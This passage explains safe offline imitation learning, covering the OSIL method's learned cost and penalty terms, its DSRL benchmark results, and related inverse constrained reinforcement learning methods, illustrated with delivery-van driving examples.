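$$-\frac{1}{|\tau|-1}\sum_{t'\in\tau,\;t'\ne t}\log\frac{e^{z_t^\top z_{t'}/u}}{\sum_k e^{z_t^\top z_k/u}},$$

where $k$ runs over all steps in the batch and $u$ is a scaling constant. The loss falls when steps from the same segment have similar representations and steps from different segments do not. Neighboring steps therefore tend to get similar costs. If running a red light has a high cost, some of it spreads to the failure to brake just before, but also to any careful driving within the same five steps. On balance this helps. When Burnwal and colleagues removed the contrastive loss, costs rose on every task except Swimmer.

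OSIL also estimates the long-term cost $Q(s,a)$, which is the total discounted cost to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. Training minimizes

$$\big(\tilde c(s,a)+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s'))-Q(s,a)\big)^2,$$

where $s'$ is the next state. For the tailgating van, $Q$ can assign a cost to closing the gap, long before any collision. With the discount factor of 0.99 that OSIL uses, a cost 20 steps later still counts 82%.

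### From return to imitation

Without rewards, OSIL can't maximize the return directly. Burnwal and colleagues instead derive a lower bound on it. If $\pi_U$ is the policy behind the unlabeled trips and $J$ the expected return, then

$$J(\pi)\;\ge\;J(\pi_U)-\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\max_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_U(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|s)\big)},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest advantage, positive or negative, of any action under $\pi$. A policy that stays close to the logged drivers in every state can't earn much less than they do. Burnwal and colleagues therefore minimize the KL divergence, replacing the maximum over states with the average over logged states. That average equals the behavioral cloning loss plus a constant, so the search for a high return becomes imitation.

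The bound explains why cloning is reasonable here, but it guarantees little. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $\epsilon$ is 1. A divergence of only 0.25 in a single state then makes the subtracted term 100, which is the largest possible discounted return. If 10% of the drivers run a light and the van never does, the divergence is infinite, so the bound doesn't cover the safest policy.

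Burnwal and colleagues accept large divergences in rarely visited states because the policy is unlikely to reach them. This is less reassuring for safety, since emergencies are also rare states.

The cloning term also copies wrong turns as readily as clean driving, so OSIL needs unlabeled trips with high returns. With logs of mixed skill, an engineer could multiply the cloning term by a confidence score and rely on the penalty for safety. Burnwal and colleagues didn't test this combination, but they call relaxing the high-return requirement an important next step.

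### How a penalty differs from a low weight

The policy minimizes the cloning loss plus the penalty:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\left[\log\pi(a|s)\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[Q(s,\pi(s))\right].$$

The paper averages the penalty over starting states $s_0$. With $Q$ held fixed, the penalty directly changes the policy only in the states where training evaluates it. Those states therefore have to come from whole trips, or the van would learn to leave the depot carefully but simply imitate the demonstrations for the rest of the trip.

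Suppose the van either stops at a light or drives on, and stopping has no long-term cost. Let $p$ be the probability of driving on, $q$ the share of logged drivers who did so, and $\Lambda$ the long-term cost of driving on multiplied by $\lambda$. The loss in this state is

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)+\Lambda p.$$

The table compares its solution with weighted cloning for the two junctions from the discussion of low weights.

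| Training method | Junction where 10% drove on | Night junction where all drove on |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 10% | 100% |
| Weights of 0.9 for stopping, 0.1 for driving on | 1.2% | 100% |
| Penalty $\Lambda=1$ | 5.1% | 100% |
| Penalty $\Lambda=10$ | 0.9% | 10% |
| Penalty $\Lambda=100$ | 0.1% | 1% |

At the night junction, where no logged driver stopped and no positive weight has any effect, a penalty above 1 makes the van stop some of the time. But no finite penalty brings the probability $p$ of not stopping to zero, because the cloning loss grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero.

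With continuous actions, even a small penalty has an effect. Suppose every driver drives down a residential street at 45 km/h, and the cloning loss for driving at speed $v$ is $(v-45)^2/50$. Any positive weight on these demonstrations leaves the best speed at 45. If each km/h above the limit of 30 adds 0.3 to the penalty, the best speed is 37.5, and if it adds 0.6, the best speed is 30.

This works only if the cost estimate is right for actions that nobody recorded. If labeled and unlabeled drivers all speed on this street, the two sets don't show that driving at 30 is safer there, so the network has to generalize from other streets. The policy may also choose an unrecorded action because the network underestimates its cost.

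OSIL adjusts the size of the penalty during training:

$$\lambda=\frac{\bar\lambda}{\mathrm{mean}\left[\exp\big(Q(s,a)-Q(s,\pi(s))\big)\right]}.$$

$\lambda$ is 2.7 times its base value $\bar\lambda$ if the policy's actions cost 1 unit more than the logged ones in every state, and 0.37 times if they cost 1 unit less. This loss omits the original problem's cost budget and compares the policy with the logged drivers instead. So an engineer can't set a limit in OSIL, such as running at most one red light per trip, and can only raise or lower $\bar\lambda$ and measure the result.

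### OSIL in experiments

Burnwal and colleagues used the same six DSRL tasks as for SafeMIL but selected the data differently. The unlabeled set contained every trajectory with a return above the 50% mark, whatever its cost. The 50 labeled trajectories also had returns above this mark and came from the top 30% by cost.

| Task | Mean cost, labeled unsafe | Mean cost, unlabeled | Mean return, labeled unsafe | Mean return, unlabeled |
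|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d Velocity | 616 | 125 | 4,007 | 2,810 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 155 | 110 | 202 | 158 |
| Ant Velocity | 460 | 122 | 2,927 | 2,615 |
| Point Circle | 248 | 130 | 47.9 | 43.8 |
| Point Goal | 84 | 39 | 23.3 | 20.5 |
| Point Button | 169 | 85 | 30.7 | 27.2 |

In the reported results, OSIL was about as safe as a reference policy trained with the true rewards and costs, and it kept a high return. Its reported advantage over the best baseline across the six tasks was nearly 2.8 times. This figure appears to be a ratio of normalized costs, which set the reference policy's cost to 0, so it depends heavily on that policy, as SafeMIL's headline ratio does.

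SafeDICE's results were close to plain cloning's on most tasks. Burnwal and colleagues attribute this to its assumption that unlabeled trips are either safe or very unsafe, while costs in these tasks vary continuously. Their settings may also have contributed, because they gave SafeDICE's discriminator a smoothness penalty ten times as large as the one on OSIL's cost model. The ranking weight did better than SafeDICE and cloning but worse than OSIL. OSIL had some tuning, with one $\bar\lambda$ for the velocity tasks and another for navigation, and its results were sensitive to this value.

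To test the learned cost, Burnwal and colleagues also ran OSIL with the true cost. The results were nearly identical on the velocity tasks, but the true cost gave better results on Point Circle. On Point Goal and Point Button, the policies trained with the learned cost had low costs but lower returns than those trained with the true cost.

The lower returns may come from the data. In all six tasks, the labeled unsafe trajectories have returns 9 to 43% higher than the unlabeled ones. The cost model can use any difference between the two sets to tell them apart, so it may penalize skilled behavior as well as unsafe behavior.

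In further tests on Point Circle, performance declined gradually as the number of unsafe examples fell from 50 to 20, 10 and 5, but OSIL stayed ahead of the other methods. It also outperformed them when 20% of the labeled trajectories were random draws from the unlabeled set, though its performance fell as this share rose to 50%.

Random mislabeling weakens the comparison without reversing it. On Point Circle, the labeled set's mean cost is 118 higher than the unlabeled set's. Replacing a fifth of the labeled trajectories with random unlabeled ones reduces the gap to about 94, and replacing half reduces it to 59. Examples that all share another fault, such as poor driving, cause a different problem.

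### When the unsafe examples are also clumsy

On Point Circle and Point Goal, Burnwal and colleagues repeated the experiment with labeled trajectories that had high costs and low returns, and added low-return trajectories to the unlabeled set. None of the methods, including OSIL, learned a safe policy. The policies tended toward the high-return behavior that dominated the unlabeled data.

Burnwal and colleagues give two reasons. First, a robot can earn a low return in many ways, such as standing still, circling or heading away from the goal, and a small labeled set can't cover them all. Second, when the unlabeled set contains every combination of return and cost, a few labeled examples aren't enough to identify which behavior to imitate.

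Suppose 100 unlabeled trips consist of 60 careful ones, 30 capable but reckless ones, and 10 that are clumsy and unsafe. The labeled trips are all clumsy and unsafe. A model that assigns a cost only to clumsiness gives each labeled trip a higher cost than 90 of the 100 unlabeled trips. A model that assigns a cost only to running red lights gives it a higher cost than just 60. The pairwise loss therefore favors the cost on clumsiness, which by itself does not penalize the capable but reckless drivers.

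The experiment changed the labeled and unlabeled sets together, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed. Burnwal and colleagues consider the case outside OSIL's intended setting, but it could easily arise in a real fleet. Their SafeMIL paper suggests using accident recordings as unsafe examples. These recordings will tend to have low returns because a crash often ends the trip.

### Inferring the rule from what drivers avoid

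Constraint inference, or inverse constrained reinforcement learning, can work without unsafe examples. It usually assumes that the demonstrators maximize a known reward while obeying an unknown rule, and looks for the rule that best explains their behavior. In a common model, the probability of a trip $\tau$ is

$$P(\tau)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}\,\mathbb{1}[\tau\text{ obeys the rule}]}{Z},$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for lawful trips and 0 for others, $\beta$ measures how consistently drivers choose high returns, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

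Suppose there are three routes. A shortcut through a pedestrian zone has a return of 12, the main road 10 and a long detour 4, and every driver takes the main road. With $\beta=1$ and no rule, the model gives the main road a probability of only 12%. Forbidding the shortcut raises this to 99.8%, while forbidding only the detour leaves it at about 12%. The evidence for a rule is therefore strongest where breaking it would raise the return most, which is also where a confidence score based on return most favors violators.

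This depends on knowing the reward. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) criticizes constraint inference for requiring someone to separate the task from safety in advance, arguing that human preferences more realistically mix several unknown objectives.

The inferred rule also depends on the vehicle. According to *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025), these methods recover the states from which failure is unavoidable, not the failures themselves. The loaded van needs nearly twice the sports car's stopping distance, so a rule learned from sports cars would let the van get too close to obstacles.

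### A second meaning of confidence

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method, CA-ICRL, in which "confidence" means the probability that the inferred constraint is at least as strict as the true one. The user chooses this level in advance. It is not a measure of the quality of a step, trip or driver, and CA-ICRL assumes that all the demonstrations are optimal and lawful.

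Let $\phi(\tau)$ be the share of people who would judge trip $\tau$ safe. Because there are a limited number of expert trips, CA-ICRL represents uncertainty about $\phi$ with a beta distribution, a standard distribution for unknown proportions. At a confidence level of 90%, it uses the value that $\phi$ exceeds with 90% probability.

Suppose nine expert trips support the judgment that $\tau$ is safe and nothing counts against it. Then $\Pr(\phi\le x)=x^{10}$, and CA-ICRL uses $0.1^{1/10}=0.79$. With 99 supporting trips, it uses $0.1^{1/100}=0.98$. More data permit a looser constraint at the same confidence level, so if the policy's reward is too low under the constraint, the user knows to collect more expert trips or accept less confidence. In practice, a neural network estimates fractional counts by comparing $\tau$ with each expert trip.

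Subramanian and colleagues tested CA-ICRL on five simulated robot tasks and two driving tasks built from recordings of German highways. At 70% confidence, fewer than 30% of trajectories broke the true constraint on every robot task except the pendulum. With 150 expert trajectories on a walking task, raising the confidence level from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward. At 80% confidence, reward on the same task rose as the number of expert trajectories grew from 100 to 300.

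They treat violation rates below 30% as agreement with the 70% confidence level, but that level expresses confidence that the constraint is strict enough, while the violation rate measures how often the policy breaks the true constraint. A fleet could stay below 30% and still be unsafe, because nearly 30% of its trips could break a safety rule.

For the robot tasks, the researchers kept only expert trajectories that broke no constraint. With unfiltered logs, the two kinds of confidence could conflict. If 99 trips showed drivers running a red light and the method treated them as expert evidence, it could assign very high confidence to the conclusion that running the light is allowed, while a grader who cared about safety would give each of those trips a low confidence score.

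### Demonstrators with different skills and habits

Mixed demonstrations cause two opposite errors in constraint inference. If one driver in a hundred cuts through the pedestrian zone, a strict method must reject a rule against it, however many drivers obeyed it, because the rule would make that trip impossible under the model. Conversely, if nervous drivers avoid a fast, legal motorway, the method may infer that the motorway is forbidden. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) similarly hypothesizes that suboptimal demonstrations would lead its own method to constraints under which those demonstrations look optimal.

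Several recent methods allow for more than one kind of expert. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) assume that experts want different things but obey the same rules. Their method, MOCI, alternates between grouping the trajectories by preference and adding forbidden states that make the trajectories more probable. In a small grid world, one group of experts preferred grass and the other rocks, and both had to avoid water. MOCI's mean squared error in recovering the forbidden squares was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods.

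The grouping probably explains little of this improvement. In a separate test over 50 datasets, MOCI had an error of 0.023 with two groups and 0.027 with one, a small difference compared with the variation between datasets. All the experts were also capable and lawful. MOCI can forbid only states that no expert visited, so a single reckless trip through the pedestrian zone would prevent it from forbidding that zone.

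Experts may also obey different rules. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method that sorts trajectories by the agent likely to have produced them, then infers separate constraints for each agent. For the vans, it could infer a limit of 30 km/h for some drivers and 45 km/h for others. As with Islam's grouping by goals, someone would still have to decide which group to follow.

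*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) generates unsafe data artificially instead of collecting it. The method learns a model of how the system moves from lawful demonstrations, then uses the model to alter those demonstrations so that they earn more reward. Because the experts did not make these changes themselves, the method treats them as evidence of a violation. It also uses an optimality condition, by which it infers that if a driver stays at 30 km/h when going faster would earn more, a rule must be preventing it.

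Both steps need skilled demonstrators. A driver who does 22 km/h out of nervousness would suggest a limit of 22. If a trip includes a wrong turn, the improved version may be the same trip without it, and treating that version as unsafe would discourage good driving.

A margin can reduce this problem. If lack of skill slows a lawful driver by at most five minutes, only trips more than five minutes faster than the driver's count as evidence of a violation. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* uses a similar method and shows that it can be modified for suboptimal demonstrations. *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (2023) reports that its method is robust to such demonstrations when the constraints are affine, such as a straight boundary or a fixed speed limit. Research on inferring rewards has gone further in dropping the assumption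 that demonstrators are skilled. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) presents a method that learns from several demonstrators, none of them optimal.

Violators can be useful if someone identifies them. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, infer constraints from ranked groups of demonstrations with different levels of violation. The fleet manager could rank lawful trips above trips that ran one red light, and rank those above trips that ran several. Like OSIL, the method needs a human judgment about danger but no cost for each step.

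### Coverage of the possible harms

Like the weights learned from unsafe examples, OSIL can miss any kind of harm that its examples leave out, as Burnwal and colleagues acknowledge. A penalty can make this problem worse. If the labeled trips include no driving through pedestrian zones, a pedestrian zone will have a lower estimated cost than a road with traffic lights, as long as the van might run a light. The penalty could then steer the van into the zone even if no logged driver went there.

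Constraint inference tends to make the opposite mistake. MOCI marked some harmless squares as forbidden just because no expert had visited them. These false constraints became less common with more demonstrations and slightly more common when the grid grew but the number of demonstrations stayed at 20. They would make the vans avoid safe streets, which is slower but less dangerous than missing a real hazard. In the offline setting, the survey on inverse constrained reinforcement learning reports that results depend strongly on the proportions of expert, unsafe, and safe but suboptimal trajectories.

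*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) uses uncertainty in the current constraint estimate to choose start and goal positions for new demonstrations. In simulations and hardware experiments, this method recovered constraints more accurately than choosing the positions at random. A fleet manager could similarly send a careful driver to the streets where the inferred rule is least certain. Collecting the unsafe examples that OSIL lacks is harder, because outside a simulator someone would have to drive dangerously.
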